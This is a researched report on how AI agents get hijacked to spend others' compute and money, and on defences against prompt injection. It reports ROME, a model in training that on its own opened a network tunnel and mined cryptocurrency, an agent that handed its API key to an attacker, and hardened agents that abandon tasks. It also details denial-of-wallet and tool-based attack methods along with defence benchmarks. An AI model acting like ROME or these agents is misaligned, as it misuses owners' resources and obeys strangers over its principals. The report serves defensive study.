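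The researchers tested the attack in their own sandboxes, on models that developers have since replaced. They used short exam questions and expect the attack to work less well on complicated assignments. The study shows that an agent can do a stranger's work without its user noticing, but it gives little indication of how often a current model would comply.

### MalTool: tools that occupy the processors

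A malicious tool can also take computing power without involving the model, because its own code runs on the user's machine. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 harmful things such code could do to an agent and its user, grouped by confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect.

Two of the 13 entries are forms of resource hijacking, both listed under availability. In one, the tool gives the machine's main processor so much work that little capacity remains for anything else. In the other, it ties up the GPU with long-running jobs. A related entry, under confidentiality, covers a tool that finds the user's credentials and makes unauthorised requests to outside services, which can exhaust a quota or produce an unexpected bill.

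Zeng and colleagues define the term by whose goal the work serves, while Hu and colleagues define it by what the victim loses, which is a responsive agent. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a tool counts as working if processor use rises above a set level, whether or not the work benefits anyone. Their category therefore covers sabotage as well as theft.

The two routes also leave different traces. Work done by the model, as in LeechHijack, adds to the token bill, while work done by the tool's code shows up as load on the machine. Training the model to resist planted text cannot prevent the tool's code from doing this work, because the model only calls a tool that its user has installed. Limiting each program's processor time would restrict the tool's code but would not reduce the token bill.

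The researchers tested whether existing scanners could recognise malicious tools. They had AI coding models write 1,300 such tools and hid harmful functions in 5,727 real ones collected from public directories. The commercial AI models they tried could produce a working example at an average cost of one to four US cents. The scanners, which included conventional malware detectors and products made for agents, missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. Because the researchers created the malicious tools themselves, the results don't show how common such tools are in public directories, but they do suggest that a directory could not rely on automatic screening to keep malicious tools out.

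There are signs that the threat now extends beyond laboratory tests. In June 2026 China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that malicious skills for AI agents can trick users into running cryptocurrency-mining software and can expose sensitive data. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) describes the concern as a fast-growing grey market in unregulated extensions. Mining is an obvious use for hijacked processors because it turns computing time into money without requiring the victim's data. In the cases CNCERT describes, however, the user is tricked, and the model may have no part in the decision to run the software.

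### The ROME incident

Nobody has identified an attacker in the best-known case of an agent misusing computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the making of ROME, a model designed to act as a coding agent. Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During these attempts, the model calls tools and runs code on real servers.

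Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a research team's training servers. The servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one case it opened a tunnel, a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Firewalls are usually stricter about incoming connections than outgoing ones, so a tunnel opened from inside can give an outsider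 a way past them. The team also found that GPU capacity set aside for training had been used for mining. No task prompt included a request for mining or a tunnel, and neither was necessary for the tasks.

The match between alerts and logs is good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's own sessions. The rest of the account has little detail. It omits how much computing power the mining used, whether it earned anything, and who would have received the money. The team's sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access, but it is unclear from the account whether those restrictions were too loose or the agent got round them.

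It is also unclear which model was running. The paper reports the incident in a section on preparing training data, and other models, including Claude and a larger Qwen model, had produced some of that data. The references to reinforcement learning suggest that the model was ROME or an early version of it.

### What the press added

The incident went largely unnoticed for more than two months, until Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, pointed out the passage in a post on X in March 2026. News outlets reported on it within days, and several gave a motive for the mining. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent "apparently decided" that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes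 the mining as a way to achieve a high score or reward.

The paper reports neither. It explains the behaviour only as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" (RL is reinforcement learning). In writing on AI safety, "instrumental" usually describes a step taken towards a further goal. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the behaviour to the long-standing warning that powerful AI systems will pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their overall purpose. But the paper names no further goal, and "side effects" suggests something less purposeful. It also gives no evidence that mining raised the agent's score. Live Science concedes that the trigger is unclear, and suggests that the model's training data may have included material on mining.

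heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers ruled out prompt injection. What the paper rules out is narrower. It says that the task prompts did not ask for the behaviour, and a task prompt is only one part of what an agent reads. The team drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories to build its programming tasks, and any of them could in principle have contained planted text or a package with a hidden miner. A hidden miner fits the evidence less well, since the logs showed the agent itself taking the relevant steps. Planted text would fit it better, but the paper reports no sign of any.

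The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* is exaggerated in a different way. The paper describes the model connecting to an outside machine and misusing processors, but not copying itself or leaving Alibaba's servers. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, is also unreliable. Its AI-generated justification for listing the case is about other stories, including a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately respond to reporters' questions, so the original passage remains the best evidence.

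### When there is no attacker

Zeng and colleagues suggest checking whether four things agree: where the task came from, who owns the resource, what purposes the owner allows and who benefits. In an ordinary hijacking, the task comes from someone with no right to request it. ROME's tasks came from the team's own training software and ran on the team's own servers, so a check on who made the request would have allowed them all. Only a rule about purposes, such as one that restricted these GPUs to training, would have identified the mining as wrong.

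The repair also depends on whether the behaviour came from an attack. After an attack, investigators can look for the attacker's text, remove it and sometimes trace the account that posted it, as happened with the planted issue at Cline. When the behaviour has no outside source, the developer has to change the model or tighten the limits around it. The ROME team created new training material by building a system that planted realistic hazards, such as malicious files and misleading tool descriptions, in otherwise harmless tasks and produced example runs in which the agent avoided them. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

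Unlike an accident, an attacker can study a defence and try something else. Reinforcement learning narrows this difference, because training repeats a task many times and strengthens whatever scores well. A model can therefore find a gap in its restrictions and keep using it, even if nobody was looking for one. It is not known whether this happened with ROME.

The firewall caught ROME by monitoring its network traffic, regardless of the reason for that traffic. But mining is easy for a firewall to detect because the miner has to contact servers that a training run doesn't need. The agent on Moltbook sent its calls to the same model service it used every day, so a rule about network traffic would not have flagged them.

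## What the misuse costs

When an agent does a stranger's work through its usual account, a larger bill may be the only trace. Besides metered model calls, the victim may have to pay for cloud machines and electricity, lose working time while a service is slow or switched off, and spend days investigating and replacing credentials. Most published figures cover model calls and cloud machines because providers invoice for them.

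### How the bill for one session grows

Companies that sell access to language models charge for each token the model reads or writes. An agent's harness resends the conversation at every step, so the user pays for an early tool result again on every later call. A denial-of-wallet attack exploits this to run up the user's bill.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied an attacker who controls what a tool returns but has no access to the victim's machine or credentials. The user has already approved the tool and gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent stays within its permissions throughout. The tool's answer looks relevant but contains a lot of padding and a reason to call the tool again.

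Suppose the starting prompt has $P$ tokens and every tool result adds $T$. The first call costs $P$ input tokens, the second $P+T$, the third $P+2T$, and so on. Over $N$ calls the total is

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With $P$ = 5,000, $T$ = 10,000 and $N$ = 20, the terms come to 100,000 and 1,900,000, so the session uses 2,000,000 input tokens, 400 times as many as the first call. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per million tokens, the session costs 6 dollars. Doubling the number of calls to 40 would quadruple the cost to 24 dollars.

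The formula assumes the harness keeps everything. It also leaves out the model's own output, which adds to the bill, and the discount some providers give on recently processed text, which reduces it.

In a small test on GPT-5.5, researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first of several tool results. Each of the next three calls was about 400 tokens larger than normal, although the later results had no padding. When the researchers padded every result, the excess rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent found the right document each time, so a user who looked only at the answer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

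### What one session costs

The main experiment had 243 runs on six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old. In the most extreme run, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens as in its first call. This ratio makes the attack look worse than it is, because on five of the six families the model also read between 24 and 55 times as many tokens as in its first call during the median legitimate session.

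Zhang and colleagues could calculate costs at list prices for 78 of 256 sessions. Attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and 3.40 dollars at most, while the most expensive legitimate session cost 2.5 cents. However, the comparison included only nine legitimate sessions, and they involved a different task. A better-matched test used the same four-step workflow with and without an attack, and accounted for discounts. In that test, the simplest version of the attack raised the cost by 25 per cent at one provider and 31 per cent at the other. A version that began with small results did not change the cost at one provider and slightly lowered it at the other. The large bills came mostly from sessions in which the agent kept going for many turns.

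One attacked session therefore costs little. Losing 100,000 dollars would take about 29,000 sessions at the highest cost in the study, or about 122,000 sessions at the average cost. A developer who runs a few sessions a day might never notice. The attack endangers a company that runs agents in bulk without a spending cap, or the many users of one popular tool. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often anyone attempts the attack. The attacker gains nothing directly from the extra calls, so the motive would have to be something like spite, rivalry or extortion.

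If the victim runs the model on its own machines, the misuse wastes electricity and slows the service. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote the text of ordinary tools so that an agent would call the same tool repeatedly and write long outputs before getting its answer. Energy use rose to between 100 and 560 times the normal level. The attack also filled up to 74 per cent of the GPU memory that holds the model's working record of its conversations, leaving less for other users. The agents still did their jobs. With Llama 3.3 on one set of tasks, the attack worked and the agent finished the task in 96.2 per cent of cases, compared with a normal completion rate of 98.1 per cent.

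In the study's largest increase in output, the model wrote 57,255 tokens instead of 87, a 658-fold rise from a very low base. At an assumed 15 dollars per million output tokens, the longer output would cost 86 cents.

### Spending limits

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits for the harness to check before it passes a tool result back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

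| Limit | What it restricts | Moderate setting |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Tokens per call and per session | 20,000 per call, 50,000 per session |
| Growth | Increase in the prompt from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the increase is above 2,000 |
| Tool calls | How often the agent can use tools | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 in total |
| Spending | Total cost of the session | 10 cents |

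In the worked example, the moderate size limit would stop the session before the third call, because that call's prompt would be 25,000 tokens. The session would cost 6 cents instead of 6 dollars.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at every setting. The growth limit stopped most of them and gave a false alarm in only 2 of 1,050 legitimate runs. The other limits interrupted legitimate work more often. The moderate limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. When the researchers made that limit depend on whether the prompt was also growing, it interrupted none of the 60, though the 10-cent cap still stopped seven.

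In a separate test of 24 tasks, the 10-cent cap halted nine, each with nine of its ten milestones complete. Another cap, which could rise to 16 cents as the agent made verified progress, halted none. The larger budget could explain this result, so the test does not show that checking progress helps.

If a cap is too low, an attacker who reaches it costs the company work instead of money, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt the company. A coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for one request would also need a much higher cap than these settings allow, so an attacker could spend more before reaching it.

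The harness can also reduce what it resends. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping old tool results whole, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries that the harness wrote by fixed rules. On 12 tasks that needed facts from earlier steps, agents with deleted history completed only 2 at each of two providers. With summaries, they completed 10 at one and 11 at the other. On a companion set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21 to 36 per cent more than either alternative. Summaries are clearly the better choice here, but each step in these tasks supplied one distinct record, which suits a fixed rule. Such a rule might not keep the right details from a long search for a software bug.

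Few tool developers have built in any of these limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for MCP servers and the software that connects to them. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, only one limited cost, and none had all four. This is weak evidence about agents themselves, because the researchers themselves argue that the limits belong in the harness. The maintainers of MCP's official Python toolkit said the same when the researchers reported the problem. The researchers also could not see limits that a deployer sets outside the code.

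### Bills from stolen credentials

The largest documented bills come from stolen keys and cloud accounts. Most of these cases involved no agent, so while they show how much unauthorised use can cost, they don't show how often an agent would allow it.

An agent played a part in a theft from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a rented cloud machine, and a software flaw had silently disabled the machine's login page. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the machine and asked an agent for its API key. Agents usually refuse such requests in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, but this one complied. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was not billed for the credits because the model's developer had donated them.

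That is also part of the reason METR took so long to notice. Its own experiments use huge numbers of tokens and often produce odd errors, and with free credits nothing naturally limited spending. Only the provider can cap spending on a stolen key, and at the time it was not possible to set a limit on a key of this kind. A limit in the harness is useful against denial of wallet and resource hijacking, but it would not have helped here because the attacker took the key and made calls without going through the agent.

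Security researchers call the theft of paid AI access "LLMjacking". The security company Sysdig (2024) warned that losses could pass 100,000 dollars a day and described a victim who lost 30,000 dollars in three hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases exceeded 100,000 dollars in a single day. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some lost a total of 1 million dollars before anyone cut off the access, according to David (2026), in *LLMjacking*.

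One break-in can expose many customers' keys. In October 2026 intruders got into Railway, a cloud platform for running applications, and decrypted stored secrets. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) says at most about 100,000 workspaces were affected, or 1.85 per cent of the total. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the thieves used the stolen keys to consume about $740,000 worth of AI services.

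For a small business the loss can be hundreds of times its normal bill. Three developers in Mexico who usually paid Google about 180 dollars a month reported charges of 82,314 dollars over two days in February 2026, according to Techzine. The person who runs the website of a family tyre shop in Brazil gives a similar account in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The shop had a Google Maps key, created in 2021 and used on its public website. When the writer later turned on Google's Gemini models for another project, the old key gained access to them too. The shop's usual bill was about 44 dollars a month, but in June 2026 Google charged it 7,500 dollars within an hour, with another 6,500 pending. Both accounts come from the victims, who disputed the charges. Who must bear such a loss is partly a legal question.

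A large part of the problem is how fast charges build up. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* reports losing that amount in about 40 minutes, or 150 dollars a minute. An email alert is little use at that rate, especially at night. The tyre shop's charges also took time to appear in Google's billing system. An effective cap has to count usage as it happens and refuse further calls automatically. METR has added spending alerts to its keys where it can, which should shorten a three-week theft but would do much less against a 40-minute one.

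### What the attacker earns

Thieves often earn much less than their victims lose. The best-documented example is a New York criminal case that involved no AI agent. In 2021, Charles Parks used false business details to open accounts with two cloud providers and mined cryptocurrency on their machines. He took more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025). A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

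Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* found a far wider gap. It traced about 8,100 dollars in cryptocurrency to a criminal group called TeamTNT and put the cost to the owners of the hijacked machines at more than 430,000 dollars, or 53 dollars for every dollar mined. This ratio is less reliable than the court's figures because the cost is an estimate based on machine rental prices, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* notes that the group may have had other wallets that Sysdig did not find. The return also depends on the currency, its price at the time and the type of machine. Still, both cases support the conclusion that mining on rented machines can be profitable for someone who doesn't pay the rent, even when a paying customer would lose heavily.

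Thieves can also resell AI access directly, and Sysdig now describes an underground marketplace for it. David reports that a service called Jet Night offers unlimited use for about 60 dollars a month, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. At that price, a reseller would need nearly 1,700 subscribers to take in 100,000 dollars a month, an amount some victims lost in a day.

Intruders may want privacy or scarce hardware as well as money. SiliconANGLE reports that Google linked a suspected Chinese espionage group to activity in which intruders ran freely downloadable AI models inside victims' cloud accounts. This kept their prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial AI services. In a separate case in April, an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense. The market price of the computing is a poor measure of what it is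 worth to intruders with these motives.

### Interrupted work and clean-up

Trend Micro, a security company, warns that mining on a website's server can take the site offline, and Infosecurity Magazine adds that the strain wears out hardware. The response to an attack can interrupt services for longer than the attack itself. Bot Mutiny's *Railway Says Hackers May Have Decrypted Customer Secrets* (2026) reports that Railway paused all deployments while it investigated, so customers could not release new versions of their software. METR switched off nearly all its public services in May 2026 after a tip that hackers were targeting it, although it found no sign that they had reached any private data.

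People who have lost nothing may also have to do clean-up work. Railway advised every user to replace all the credentials they had stored with it and to check the logs of the services those credentials opened. It later found that intruders had decrypted secrets in fewer than 2 per cent of workspaces. But it did not know that on the first day, and waiting to find out would have given the intruders more time to use the stolen credentials.

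After the March theft, METR revoked the researcher's access, copied the compromised machine for examination, replaced its credentials and wiped the researcher's laptop. An outside security firm checked the findings. METR has since hired a head of security and plans to hire more staff. It does not say how much any of this cost, but because it had received its credits free, the clean-up may well have cost more of its own money than the theft.

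A small business may have to do the investigation itself. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes using Google's monitoring records to trace 593,546 of about 594,000 calls to the old Maps key. This worked because the shop had no reason of its own to use that key for Gemini. The owner of a hijacked agent could not separate the calls by key and would have to read through the agent's conversations to work out which calls to dispute.

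## The case for training the model to ignore planted instructions

Spending caps limit the damage after an agent has followed instructions planted by a stranger. AI companies also try to prevent agents from following such instructions by training the model to read them without acting on them.

The argument for training the model is that no other part of the system can interpret the text. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a colleague's email and carry out the requests in it. The email is untrusted content, but the user wants the agent to follow it. If someone has slipped a request for the customer list into the quoted text at the bottom, the agent should ignore that request and do the rest. A rule in the harness can't easily separate the planted request from the colleague's, because both arrive in one message and may need the same tools. Separating them requires a language model to work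 out what each sentence means and whether the user would want it followed.

Training also protects people who take no precautions. A company trains a model once, and every product built on it becomes more resistant, including products whose developers gave an agent more tools than it needed, as Cline's did. Controls outside the model depend on each deployer getting them right. Poireault reports that Fogel thinks most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Fogel added that lists of pre-approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on the list. Training the model to resist requires no such list, adds no approval steps and removes no tools, so in principle the user loses nothing.

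### Ranking instructions and marking data

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in a web page or tool result. They generated examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting text. Where the two were compatible, the model learned to follow both. For web pages and tool results the rule was stricter, and the model learned to ignore any instruction it found there. That rule suits an agent summarising a web page, but taken literally it would rule out acting on the colleague's email.

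Ranking works only if the model knows where each passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this more by style than by role labels. In StruQ, a defence that Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, the application supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary software puts reserved markers around each and deletes anything in the data that looks like a marker, so an attacker cannot fake the start of a new instruction. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer responds only to the real one.

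SecAlign, which an overlapping group published later that year, changed the training. StruQ shows the model only the right answer, whereas SecAlign shows it two answers to each prompt $x$. One, $y_u$, does what the user asked, and the other, $y_a$, obeys the attacker. Training then reduces this quantity:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

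Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The quantity falls as the user's answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the attacker's answer less likely, so the model learns to avoid the attacker's answer as well as to give the user's.

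Meta SecAlign (2025) applied the method to Meta's Llama models, added a separate role for untrusted data, and released the resulting weights. Outsiders can therefore study the trained models' internals directly, which they cannot do with the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

These designs come close to the separate slots Willison hoped for in 2022. Software can keep planted text in the data channel if the application put it there, but only training makes the model treat that channel as data.

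### Training against automated attackers

People cannot write enough example attacks by hand, so developers train a second model to attack the agent. They use reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker model whenever its text makes the agent do something the user did not ask for. They then retrain the agent on the attacks that worked, rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the attacker's instructions.

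*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment from November in which training on more attacks produced a less resistant agent. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen.

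| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the worst new attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The researchers partly blame repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its own by changing capital letters. An agent retrained on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks learns to resist those tricks but remains vulnerable to others.

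Forty tasks is a small sample, and chance could account for some of the gap. The researchers also chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. It undermines the common boast that an agent has faced thousands of successful attacks, because that count doesn't show how many different attacks there were.

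The same team built PIPETTE, a system that sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker model an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded in less than half a per cent of attempts on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak spots.

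Agents hardened by standard methods can learn to abandon a task as soon as anything looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE seems to have avoided this. With no attack present, its version of Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 per cent of tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent for the original. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, that would be a difference of three tasks. This is too small to show an improvement, but it suggests that an agent can resist attacks without becoming much less useful.

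### Classifiers beside the model

A developer can also leave the agent's model as it is and train a separate classifier to monitor it. An input classifier checks each tool result and flags or removes text that looks like an injected instruction. An output classifier checks the agent's proposed tool calls and blocks any that look dangerous. Anthropic uses both in Claude Code as part of "auto mode", the default permission setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 argues that an attack would have to defeat the two independently.

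How much the second layer adds depends on how independent the two classifiers' mistakes are. If each misses 5 per cent of attacks, only 0.25 per cent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but the figure could be close to 5 per cent when they tend to miss the same attacks. Having one check the incoming text and the other the outgoing action should help, but a plausible reason for an ordinary-looking action could still get past both.

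*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual weaknesses of input classifiers. They miss attacks phrased in ways the training examples did not cover, their false alarms remove information the agent needed, and they perform worse when the subject or format of the tool results changes. Developers often run these filters on every tool result, so users face delays and lose work even when nobody is attacking, which is nearly all the time.

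Their alternative is to measure influence instead of wording. The check runs only when the agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or running a program. A smaller model estimates how probable that action would be if one piece of the prompt were missing. For an action $Y$, a prompt $C$ and a piece $X$, the influence of the piece is

$$\Delta_X=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

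Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent proposes a payment. With the full prompt the payment has a probability of 0.9. Without the user's request it has 0.6, and without the email 0.001. The request's influence is then about 0.4 and the email's about 6.8. The email is driving the payment, so the system has another model clean the email, blanks out the agent's reasoning since it read the email, and lets it decide again. (The full method also adjusts for the length of the action.)

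In tests on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero, with usefulness and speed close to those of an undefended agent. They also derive an upper limit of $T M e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$ on the chance of a harmful action in a task with $T$ steps and $M$ possible harmful actions. $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the cleaned text still favours that action. The limit therefore assumes that the cleaning works, and an attacker would try to defeat that step.

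The method is a clever way to handle unfamiliar wording, though it may not work well for the colleague's email, where the agent is supposed to act on untrusted text. No filter on retrieved text will help when the stranger's request arrives in the user's role, as it did in ResourceHijackBench.

### What the laboratories report

The card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. People in public competitions wrote attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan selected 1,804 that worked against several of them. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if the agent leaks or destroys data, compromises a system or makes an unwanted payment.

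| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | | | 9.2% |
| Most other models | | | 24–53% |

Anthropic turned off its injection classifiers for this test, so the low rates are mostly due to the models themselves. In about a quarter of Fable 5.1's runs, filters against misuse in biology and hacking passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, but attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time when it operated a screen, 0.3 per cent when it wrote code and never when it only called tools.

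The benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, and such sets go out of date quickly. In July, according to The Decoder, the attack success rate against Opus 5 on the same benchmark was 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. By September, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report, the rate was 4.8 per cent. The new attacks are the most likely reason. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0 per cent may also rise when Gray Swan next updates the set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

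Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can give "a false sense of security", and also tests its models with attackers that refine their text as they go. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that read the June card for Fable 5, reports that such attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41 per cent, down from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that rate is the share of attempts that succeed, an attacker who used all 200 could still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

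Earlier results show that repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February, failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

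For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The result is impressive, but if the scenarios are treated as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The attacks in Anthropic's later browser test were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so that test measures how well a new model resists older attacks. Some of those attacks still succeeded against newer models when Anthropic turned off its safeguards.

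*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays figures that OpenAI published on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to override its ranking of instructions and 97.13 per cent of indirect injections, so nearly 3 in 100 indirect injections succeeded. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads text written by strangers. It can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.1 per cent, because the two companies used different attacks.

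Google's Gemini 4 Carbon apparently does very well on existing tests. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, describes itself as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against that model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such failures. Its benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and bases its attacks on ones the company has found in real products. A perfect score on shorter tasks may therefore not carry over to long office tasks.

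Comparisons between companies' models would be more informative if testers varied only one factor at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes such a method, based on a study of 14 models, with attacks that adapt to the model under test. Anthropic's table does not meet this standard, because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards switched on.

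### Whether a low rate is enough

The companies training models this way do not expect it to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. Anthropic still called it "far from a solved problem" when announcing a large improvement in Opus 4.5. The security expert Bruce Schneier said in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

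Research supports caution about published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that defeated 12 of them, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

That result should lower confidence in any defence that only its inventors have tested. But it does not show that the models of late 2026 are equally weak, because the laboratories now run their own tests against adaptive attackers, and the measured rates of successful attacks have fallen within months.

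A model can also get better at resisting injections while remaining too trusting in other ways. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An attacker who wants to use an agent's computing power or accounts may have more success by falsely claiming permission than by planting a command.

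Supporters of training reply that an imperfect defence can still be useful, because each fall in the success rate makes an attacker's work harder. Ready-made attacks stop working, so the attacker has to develop new ones, which takes skill and many attempts. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and is more likely to be discovered after repeated failures.

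The reply is strongest when the attacker wants one particular victim. Someone trying to get into a single company's systems must keep sending text to the same agent, which gives the company many chances to notice. An attacker who will take any victim can spread the attempts out, as in Anthropic's example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 17.8 per cent, the email would hijack about 178 agents, and at 0.1 per cent, about one. The lower rate removes most of the harm and would probably deter an attacker hoping to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked machines, but the attack on Cline needed only one hijacked agent.

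## The case for keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

Training lowers the odds that planted text will fool a model, but nobody can list in advance the texts that still will. Some security researchers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually succeed, and design the surrounding software so that a fooled model cannot take a harmful action. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

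The main argument for this approach is that attackers choose their wording, but a software rule can work regardless of wording. A rule against sending money to account numbers found in strangers' emails works as well against a persuasive request as against a clumsy one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the 12 defences Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke were all probabilistic, meaning that they made a successful attack less likely without ruling it out.

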